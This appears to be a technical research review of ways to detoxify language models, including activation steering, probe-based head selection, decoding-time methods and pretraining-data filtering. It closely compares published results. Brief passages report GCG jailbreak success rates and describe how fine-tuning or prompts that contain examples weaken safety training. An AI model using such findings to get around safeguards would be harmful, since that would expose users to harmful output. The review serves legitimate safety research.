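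A steering direction affects the next word only through the model's later layers, which learned during pretraining how to respond to different activations. If those layers don't use a direction, shifting activations along it has little effect. The anti-expert in DExperts, by contrast, affects the next word directly because it gives every possible token a probability.

Toxicity is also easier to probe than truthfulness, because a single swearword may be enough to identify a toxic text, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the question and on facts about the world. A probe can therefore do well by detecting swearwords rather than toxicity itself.

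### Why a good probe can give a poor steering direction

If the toxic examples come from a football forum and the harmless ones from Wikipedia, a probe could separate them almost perfectly by topic or style. Steering along the probe's direction would then make the text more encyclopaedic and less about football, but the text could still contain insults, phrased more formally.

Choosing both sets from the same source would not remove the problem. A probe can reach high accuracy by detecting that a swearword has already appeared, but the attention head that carries this information does not necessarily make the next swearword more likely.

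Probes also give more weight to reliable differences than to large ones. Suppose a head produces two independent numbers. The first averages 2 on toxic texts and 0 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 2. The second averages 0.2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear classifier weights each number by the difference between its two averages divided by its variance, which gives 2 / 4 = 0.5 for the first and 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 for the second. The probe's direction therefore lies almost entirely along the second number, while the difference of the class means, (2, 0.2), lies almost entirely along the first. If the later layers respond mainly to the first number, steering along the probe's direction barely changes what they respond to.

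*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a range of directions between these two extremes, comparing them at the same level of side effects. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of the means than the best direction for probing was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, and toxicity might behave differently. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images, uses steering to test probes, because probes often find features that don't affect the output.

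A layer can also hold information in a form that steering cannot easily use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the next word from a layer's activations. One applies the model's output step directly, and the other first corrects the activations with a small trained network. Where the second does much better, the layer holds the information but steering is unlikely to work.

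### Choosing heads by their effect on toxicity

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, found the same gap for toxicity between how accurately a probe on a head detects it and how much the head affects it. Removing the outputs of the 36 heads with the most accurate toxicity probes in LLaMA-3-8B lowered the average toxicity of its text by only 4% and more than doubled perplexity, from 13.0 to 30.5. Removing just the first 12 of these heads raised toxicity by 3%.

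Wang and colleagues' own method ranks heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that the text would be toxic with a certain feature of the head's output and would not be toxic without it. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so they calculate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from the head's output and from 32 numbers that summarise what the heads have in common, such as topic and style. Removing the 36 highest-ranked heads lowered toxicity by 16%, with perplexity at 16.1.

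The ranking comes from labelled texts and recorded activations, without any change to the model. Interpreting it as causal therefore assumes that the 32 numbers capture topic and style well enough. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure. The removal experiment is better evidence that the highly ranked heads are involved in writing toxic text.

They then shifted the selected heads' activations along the difference between the class means. They used pairs of texts with similar content so that this direction would not reflect topic. For ToxiGen, Vicuna-13B wrote a toxic and a harmless paraphrase of each statement. ParaDetox already paired toxic sentences with harmless versions written by people. The table gives the average Detoxify score of each model's output.

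| Model | ToxiGen, unchanged | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by causal estimate | ParaDetox, unchanged | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by causal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 | 0.456 | 0.435 | 0.381 |

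Steering the heads chosen by the causal ranking reduced toxicity by 10% to 40%. This was better than steering the heads chosen by probe in every row, although some of the margins are smaller than the variation between the two halves of the data. The heads chosen by probe also reduced toxicity, so a head can be useful for steering even when removing it has no effect.

Stronger settings reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent. With 72 heads and an α of 10, LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity score on ParaDetox fell to 0.011, while its fluency rating dropped from 1.47 to 0.45 on a scale where 2 is fluent. The lower toxicity may partly reflect this loss of fluency, since a model that can't write proper sentences will also write few insults. Even the setting in the table, with 36 heads and an α of 5, lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

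On Vicuna-13B, the toxicity score was 0.213 without steering and between 0.204 and 0.215 with it, which hardly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that this test confirms the method works on larger models. Two of the researchers also rated text from LLaMA-3-8B on 60 prompts. The share they judged toxic fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, a difference of about three texts.

A variant of the method builds a separate direction for each prompt from the labelled pairs most similar to it. This lowered LLaMA-3-8B's ToxiGen score from 0.183 to 0.173. When the researchers shuffled the harmless texts among the retrieved pairs as a control, the score returned to 0.248, almost the same as without steering. They conclude that matching the pairs by meaning is essential. But their published formula for this control takes a plain average of the differences, so shuffling the harmless texts would not change the direction,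 and something else must explain the higher score.

### Steering only some tokens and some numbers

Inference-time intervention applies the same shift whether or not the text so far is toxic. Two later methods adjust the intervention to the text. CAST steers only if the current activations resemble those of a chosen condition, such as toxic text. DSAS sets the strength of the shift using the output of a probe, which is good at recognising context, so the shift is close to zero on harmless text.

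Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a choice of which numbers to shift. They work on the long list of activations between layers and not on single heads. In Gemma 3 4B, the list has 2,560 numbers, which they call neurons. Their update is

h_new = h + α × g(h) × m_sep × m_post × v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the difference of the class means, and g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS. The factors m_sep and m_post are 0 or 1 for each neuron.

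The first factor, m_sep, keeps only neurons whose values separate toxic from harmless prompts more clearly than chance would explain. The separation can be slight. With the 5,000 prompts of each kind used here, a neuron passes if a random toxic prompt gives it a higher value than a random harmless one more than 54% or less than 46% of the time.

The second factor, m_post, depends on the current text. The program fits one bell curve to each neuron's values on toxic prompts and another to its values on harmless prompts, then shifts the neuron only if its current value matches the toxic curve better. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on toxic prompts and 0 on harmless ones, with the same spread. The program would shift a value of 1.7 but not 0.5, because shifting a value that is already harmless has no benefit and could disturb the model.

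Fereidouni and colleagues tested the method on 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with ten continuations each. For every method, they reported the lowest toxicity achieved while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering a general knowledge score by at most 3%. On an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the share of toxic continuations was 6.52% without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. On Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%, and using m_post without m_sep lowered the share further, to 1.86%.

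They chose the threshold for m_sep on the same Gemma experiment that gave the 0.48%, which could make the result look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because the other thresholds they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. These percentages are also rates per continuation. If continuations were independent, a rate of 0.48% would mean that 11% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with 81% without steering.

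A much cruder rule can also work. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) decide at random whether to steer each token, using a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Each steered token becomes part of the text that the model continues, which may be why the effect carries over to the unsteered tokens.

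### Measuring the distance to toxic text

SASA, short for self-disciplined autoregressive sampling, reads the model's activations without shifting them. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* describes how it uses the activations to score candidate words. The researchers first ran 2 million labelled online comments through the model and recorded its final representation of each. They then calculated a boundary between the toxic and harmless comments:

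w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) / 2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average representations of harmless and toxic comments, and Σ describes how the representations vary around these averages. The boundary passes through b, halfway between the averages, and is perpendicular to w. The vector w is a probe's direction, as in the two-number example, because dividing by the variance gives more weight to reliable differences.

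During generation, the program calculates the distance from the boundary that the text would have after each likely next token:

m(token) = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

The vector g is the model's representation of the text with that token added. A positive distance means that g is on the harmless side. Softmax turns the distances into shares that add up to 1, and the program adds β times each token's share to its logit.

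Suppose a polite word, a neutral word and an insult have logits of 0, 1 and 2, so the insult has a probability of 67%. If their distances are 1, 0 and −1, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β at 5, the new logits are about 3.3, 2.2 and 2.5, and the insult's probability falls to 24%. With dozens of candidates, each share is much smaller, which helps explain why the experiments used values of β up to 500.

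The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, with β at 500.

| Model | Prompts | Without SASA | With SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Harmless | 19.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmless | 19.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Hardest | 97.4% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Hardest | 89.2% | 17.1% |

On harmless prompts, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 12.1 for GPT-2 Large and from 5.1 to 7.6 for Llama 2 7B. The larger drop in toxicity for Llama 3.1 may mean that instruction tuning gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, as the paper suggests. But Llama 3.1 is also newer and was pretrained differently, and the experiment did not include its base version.

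SASA uses far more labels than Li and colleagues needed for truthfulness. It also defines toxicity broadly, counting a comment as toxic if its label is above zero, whereas DExperts required half of the annotators to call it toxic.

### What to expect on a filtered base model

The papers on SASA, CausalDetox and GAPS do not describe any of their models as pretrained on text filtered for toxicity. SASA's tests included two base models, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B. CausalDetox was tested mainly on instruction-tuned models. A filtered base model would be a new case for these three methods, but *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* has already applied inference-time intervention to small base models, including one pretrained only on C4, which the paper treats as almost free of toxic text.

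Self-debiasing has no effect if the toxic line it adds to the prompt does not make slurs more likely. Inference-time intervention, by contrast, always applies a shift, because the average activations of any two sets of texts differ at least slightly and the calculation therefore always returns a direction. If that direction has little to do with toxicity, the shift will change the topic, make the text less fluent, or reduce toxicity by a small amount that any disturbance might have caused.

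For example, if a slur hardly ever appears in the filtered corpus, pretraining changes its embedding very little from its random starting values. A probe trained on labelled examples that contain the slur could still become very accurate by detecting the unfamiliar token. But the later layers would never have learned to connect that signal with hostile writing, so steering against it might not make hostile writing less likely.

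Steering might still work on a model trained on filtered data, because the shift points towards harmless text, which the model knows well. Moving its activations from those of an angry quarrel towards those of a calm conversation may prevent many insults, even if the model lacks detailed knowledge of them. This would help most with open hostility and least with coded insults and politely worded stereotypes.

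Steering could have worse side effects on a model that saw little toxic text in pretraining than on an ordinary model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* assumes that a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. It calls a feature entangled if its direction lies close to another feature's, and suggests that toxicity becomes more entangled when toxic text is rare in pretraining. Suppose the directions for toxicity and strong emotion have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical. Shifting the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also shifts them 8 units away from strong emotion, so the text would lose much of its emotion too. At a similarity of 0.2, the shift away from emotion would be only 2 units. This idea fits the paper's finding that steering worked better on models pretrained with some 4chan text than on one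 pretrained without it.

SASA would face a different risk, because it only has to recognise toxic text. Training on 2 million comments could make its boundary react to a slur that the model had rarely seen, much as GeDi's guide learns from labelled comments. SASA would still depend on how well the model's representation separates toxic from non-toxic text, and the probes that Wang, Finlayson and colleagues trained did worst on the model with the least exposure to toxic posts.

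A fair test would steer filtered and unfiltered copies of the same model, adjust α until steering degrades both equally on ordinary text, and include a random direction as a control. If the toxicity direction outperformed the random one by the same margin on both copies, filtering would not have removed the knowledge that steering needs.

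## Tests on models pretrained with more and with less toxic text

Few research teams have pretrained models on corpora with different amounts of toxic text and then tried to detoxify them. In the most direct experiment, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, researchers added posts from the forum 4chan to a cleaner corpus. The resulting models wrote more toxic text by default than models trained on the cleaner corpus alone, but less after steering. Welbl and colleagues instead removed toxic text from the training data, then applied PPLM, which adjusts a model's activations using a toxicity classifier.

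### Why rare features might be hard to steer

The team expected toxic text in pretraining to make toxicity less entangled with other features. They measure the entanglement of feature i by its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other features j

Each v is a unit vector, so E is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Three features spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other, the third can be 80 degrees from both. The third feature's entanglement then drops to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94, so one feature can become easier to separate while others become harder to separate.

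The researchers first tested this on tiny models with four activations per token. The training text cycled through the same four symbols in three different orders. One order might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D, so the model has to work out the order to predict the next symbol. Each symbol in each order is a separate feature, which makes 12 features in four dimensions. Their entanglement would be 0.43 even if they were spread out perfectly evenly. In the trained models, features of the common orders had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features of a rare order started higher, but their entanglement dropped sharply towards that level when the researchers added more examples of the order.

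The result supports the idea that rare features overlap more with others. But the researchers did not steer the tiny models. Toxicity in real text also mixes with anger, slang and politics in ways that the three symbol orders do not.

### The 4chan models and their probes

For the main experiment, the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo design on 20.1 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5%, for a total of up to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each mixture twice with different random seeds.

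The added 4chan text did little harm to general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% when it made up 20% of the training data and 31.4% when it made up 25%. Random guessing would score 25%, so all of these small models did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also report that, with four examples in the prompt, the models detected toxic ToxiGen statements steadily better as the share of 4chan text grew.

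To see how the models represent toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head using 8,960 ToxiGen statements. Probes on the model pretrained with 25% 4chan text were on average about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with high probe accuracy, which matters because inference-time intervention shifts only the most accurate heads. The interval covers only variation between heads in these two models, not variation between training runs.

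They also trained probes on Jigsaw's comments and looked up the 50 tokens closest to each probe's direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The lists also include group names, such as "Gay" for the clean model and "Jews" for the 4chan model. Steering away from these directions may therefore make a model less likely to mention those groups at all.

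### Toxicity after prompting and steering

The researchers sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the models' continuations with Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text. For steering, they shifted the 30 best heads, with α set to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong). For prompting, they put an instruction asking for respectful, unbiased output before the text.

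The table compares the clean model with the one whose training text was 10% 4chan, which gave the lowest toxicity after steering.

| Model and method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no method | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
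| MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, no method | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompting | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

A fair comparison requires the two models to have similar loss. Strong steering of the clean model gives a loss of 2.88, and medium steering of the 4chan model gives 2.85. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 compared with 19.82 for the clean model, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.28 compared with 13.33. With weak steering, the 4chan model is less toxic on both sets, though by less than five points on RealToxicityPrompts.

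The 4chan model got its lowest toxicity scores under strong steering, which raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25. The researchers did not steer the clean model hard enough to raise its perplexity as much, so there are no comparable clean results. They claim that the 4chan model with weak steering beat every baseline on toxicity and had the lowest loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, the clean model with strong steering had a lower toxicity score than the weakly steered 4chan model, and two of the clean baselines had a lower loss.

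The results on the two tests may differ because the tests cover different subjects. ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, and a board for "politically incorrect" posts probably contains a lot of hostility towards such groups. RealToxicityPrompts covers many more kinds of text, so it better tests whether a model has learned a general concept of toxicity.

The losses also fit poorly with the entanglement explanation. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23 and the clean model's by 0.12, and strong steering raised them by 0.61 and 0.28. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the 4chan model, its loss should have risen less than the clean model's at the same steering strength. Since α counts standard deviations, a model whose activations vary more along the toxic direction gets a larger shift at the same setting. The 4chan model may therefore be easier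 to detoxify partly because each unit of α moves its activations further.

The two models differed most in their response to prompting. It barely changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, from 31.15 to 31.00, but cut the 4chan model's from 46.08 to 24.84 without raising the loss. The researchers see this as evidence that the 4chan model understands toxicity better. A simpler explanation is that a formal sentence about ethical guidelines hardly ever comes before a 4chan post, so it may just steer the model away from forum style. The clean model learned its toxic language from ordinary web pages, where formal and hostile text are harder to tell apart by style.

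MEDA and INST, two methods by Prabhumoye and colleagues, keep toxic text in the corpus and label it. MEDA writes a toxicity score before some of the training samples, and INST writes a line such as "This is a non-toxic post." The same non-toxic label then goes before each prompt. In their tests, INST cut toxicity probability by about 61% on average. They compared INST with another team's results for DExperts on a similar model. DExperts cut toxicity slightly more but lowered accuracy on standard language tasks by 15%, compared with 1.3% for INST. The table seems to show results for MEDA and INST on C4 alone, which would have left little toxic text to label.

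### Fine-tuning, preference training and attacks

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on example answers and trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives toxicity scores for each share of 4chan text.

| 4chan text | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
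|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

The 4chan text made a difference of about two points at most with ordinary fine-tuning, but a large difference with DPO. After DPO, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text had less than half the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, and its loss was almost the same (2.73 compared with 2.71). The DPO results are stronger evidence than the steering results because the advantage holds on both sets of prompts at nearly the same loss.

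In a further test, they attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's writing more, which may itself have made that model comply less often.

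### How far the 4chan result carries

The clean model had also learned from toxic text. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4's documents, about 2 million, still score at least 0.5 on Perspective after Google's word-list filter. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, and it provides little evidence about a base model trained on almost none.

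All the added text came from 4chan, an extreme source, so the models learned its slang, subjects and format along with its hostility. The experiment has no control with the same amount of harmless forum text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues ran such a control with Reddit posts, and the harmless sentences did not improve their probes. Style is therefore unlikely to explain the better recognition, but it could still explain the better response to steering and prompting.

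The 4chan models also trained on more text in total. The researchers tested models trained on equal numbers of tokens only on MMLU, not on toxicity. They scored the output with Perspective and did not ask people to judge its toxicity or fluency.

The best share of 10% may apply only to models of this size. It amounts to about 2 billion tokens of 4chan, and the data for a model trained on trillions of tokens would include far more toxic text even at an ordinary share of 4%. Larger models may therefore need no added toxic text if the number of examples matters, but they might if the share matters. The researchers advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. They chose 25% as a deliberate exaggeration.

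No other team seems to have published a replication.

### PPLM on a model trained on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents. They ran PPLM on the model trained with that threshold and on the unfiltered one. Like inference-time intervention, PPLM identifies toxicity using the model's own activations and labelled comments, so this is the closest published test of such a method on a filtered base model.

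The table shows the share of prompts where at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. It covers continuations of 20 tokens and longer ones of up to 100 tokens that end with a complete sentence.

| Model | Toxic prompts, short | Harmless prompts, short | Toxic prompts, long | Harmless prompts, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 87% | 44% | 86% | 37% |
| Unfiltered with PPLM | 76% | 25% | 80% | 22% |
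| Filtered | 41% | 17% | 24% | 4% |
| Filtered with PPLM | 37% | 9% | 35% | 3% |

In the short test, PPLM worked about as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. In both models, it cut the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation by almost half, and the share of toxic prompts that did so by about a tenth. On the filtered model, Welbl and colleagues' output filter did far better than PPLM with toxic prompts. But PPLM was also weak with toxic prompts on the unfiltered model, so filtering the pretraining text does not explain this weakness.

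In the long test, PPLM made the filtered model worse on toxic prompts, raising the share from 24% to 35%, though it slightly helped the unfiltered model. Welbl and colleagues ran PPLM on 10,000 prompts and the other methods on 100,000, but if they chose the smaller set at random, the difference in sample size can't explain an 11-point gap. One possible cause is repetition, since they note that PPLM sometimes produces degenerate text, and a model that repeats itself after a toxic prompt may repeat the prompt's hostile words.

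Two other measurements suggest that the filtered model gave PPLM a weaker signal. PPLM worked best with a step size of 25 instead of 15. The classifier that PPLM trains on the model's activations was also less accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73 instead of 0.78. Welbl and colleagues say that this loss could also harm self-debiasing, but they did not test this.

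The filtered model also predicted toxic text much less accurately. On documents that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, its loss was 3.52, compared with 2.62 for the unfiltered model. On the least toxic documents, its loss was only 0.17 higher than the unfiltered model's. The filtered model's weaker overall performance cannot explain the gap, because an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters had about the same overall loss but a loss of 2.91 on the toxic documents. The filtered model could still predict a good deal of toxic text, since a loss of 3.52 is a perplexity of about 34 in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

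Perspective's scores are also less reliable for a model pretrained on filtered text. Of the filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. Some of the filtered model's outputs that still score as toxic after detoxification may therefore be harmless.

### Safety training after filtering

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for safety and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. After this, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%.

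Maini and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. When they added unsafe text that another model had rewritten with explanations, the rate of compliance with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, fell to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. These rates are only indirect evidence of whether a model writes insults.

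Another of their experiments is closer to decoding-time detoxification. They inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe training text, so that the model learned to predict the marker near such text. During generation, a modified beam search estimates how likely the marker is after each candidate text and discards the half of the candidates where it is most likely. This resembles self-diagnosis at every step, except that the model learned how to answer from labelled pretraining data. Models trained with the marker in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models trained with it only in instruction tuning. The first group was probably also trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the marker may not explain the whole gap.

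O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) responded to both sets of results in *Deep Ignorance*. They had filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. They then tested versions of Maini and colleagues' filtered model. These did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and they were vulnerable to prompts that contained examples.

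O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering pretraining data works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Toxic language seems to involve both tendencies and precise knowledge, since few documents teach the meaning of a rare slur or coded phrase.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a result similar to Maini and colleagues', but for a different kind of behaviour. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well improved models more than only filtering out discussion of AI systems that behave badly.

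*IF-GUIDE* (2025) gives evidence for reducing the influence of toxic text during training. The method estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output and suppresses what the model learns from the worst ones. The paper reports up to 10 times less toxicity than in untreated models, and up to three times less than with DPO or RAD, the decoding method that uses a reward model. Although the method does not simply delete toxic text, the results show that removing toxicity after pretraining is not always the better strategy.

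### Filtering medical text

The strongest evidence that a model can be controlled in a field it knows little about comes from medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered either whole documents or individual tokens, and they filtered tokens either by replacing the medical ones with a placeholder or by leaving them in the text but excluding them from the training loss.

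They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions while answering other requests normally. The model with medical tokens replaced refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model with those tokens excluded from the loss refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with whole documents removed learned the rule badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

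This seems to contradict the 4chan result, but Rathi and Radford explain why the two cases differ. To refuse health questions, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words in a hostile context, so a filtered model can't recognise it as unfamiliar. They tested this explanation with probes and found that the filtered models were almost as good as the unfiltered one at telling medical text from other text, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease.

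For toxicity, this suggests that a model pretrained on filtered text could learn to react to a slur it has rarely seen but fail to tell a threat from a joke when both use ordinary words. Refusing is also easier than most detoxification. Self-debiasing, for example, requires a model to predict which hostile words are likely, and a model that only detects unfamiliar words cannot do that.

### The experiment that is missing

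No published study seems to have tested self-debiasing, GeDi or DExperts on two copies of a base model, one pretrained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. A small version of the experiment would be feasible. Each training run of the 4chan models took less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so 12 runs would take at most about 2,300 GPU-hours.

Those 12 runs could cover four corpora, with three random seeds each. The first corpus would be ordinary web text. The second would replace every passage that scores above 0.5 for toxicity with a harmless passage from the same source, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did, so that the amount and style of the text stay about the same. The third would do the same with a much lower threshold. The fourth would keep the toxic passages but exclude them from the training loss, as Wang, Finlayson and colleagues did. A model trained this way should recognise toxic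 language better than it produces it, so testing a method on it would show whether the method needs one ability or both.

Each method would then run on every model. Where possible, it would also run with knowledge of toxic language from the unfiltered model, as the table shows.

| Method | With the model's own knowledge | With borrowed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis | The model judges labelled texts | The unfiltered model judges the same texts |
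| Self-debiasing | The model makes both predictions | The unfiltered model supplies the penalties |
| GeDi | A guide from the same corpus | A guide from the unfiltered corpus |
| DExperts | Added models from the same corpus | Added models from the unfiltered corpus |
| Contrastive decoding | A small model from the same corpus | A small model from the unfiltered corpus |
| Inference-time intervention | Directions from the model's activations | None, because two models' activations do not correspond |

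All the models would need the same vocabulary. If a method works on the filtered model only with knowledge from another model, the filtered model lacks the signal the method needs. For inference-time intervention, the control would be a random steering direction.

Filtered models write little toxic text, so measuring toxicity only in generated text would miss much of what the experiment could show. A more sensitive test would cut human-written hostile sentences off just before the hostile word and record how much the toxic line or the anti-expert raises that word's probability. Separate results for open insults, threats, rare slurs, coded phrases and politely worded stereotypes would show which kinds of knowledge filtering removes.

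The experiment would still need generated text to show that a method reduces toxicity in practice. In Welbl and colleagues' short test, the filtered model's result on toxic prompts implies that about 2% of single continuations were toxic, if continuations were independent. Reliably detecting a reduction of one quarter from that rate would take roughly 10,000 independent continuations per condition, and more in practice because continuations of the same prompt resemble each other. The experiment should run each method at several strengths, so that methods can be compared at settings that raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. Because Perspective closes at the end of 2026, an open classifier with a fixed version would have to score the texts, and people would have to judge a sample of them.

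An easier first step would be to run self-debiasing on Maini and colleagues' models, some of which other researchers have already tested. Their corpus is mostly educational web pages, so even a model trained on the unfiltered version may have learned little abusive language. A difference in results between the filtered and unfiltered models would be informative, but finding none would be only weak evidence that self-debiasing doesn't depend on toxic pretraining text.
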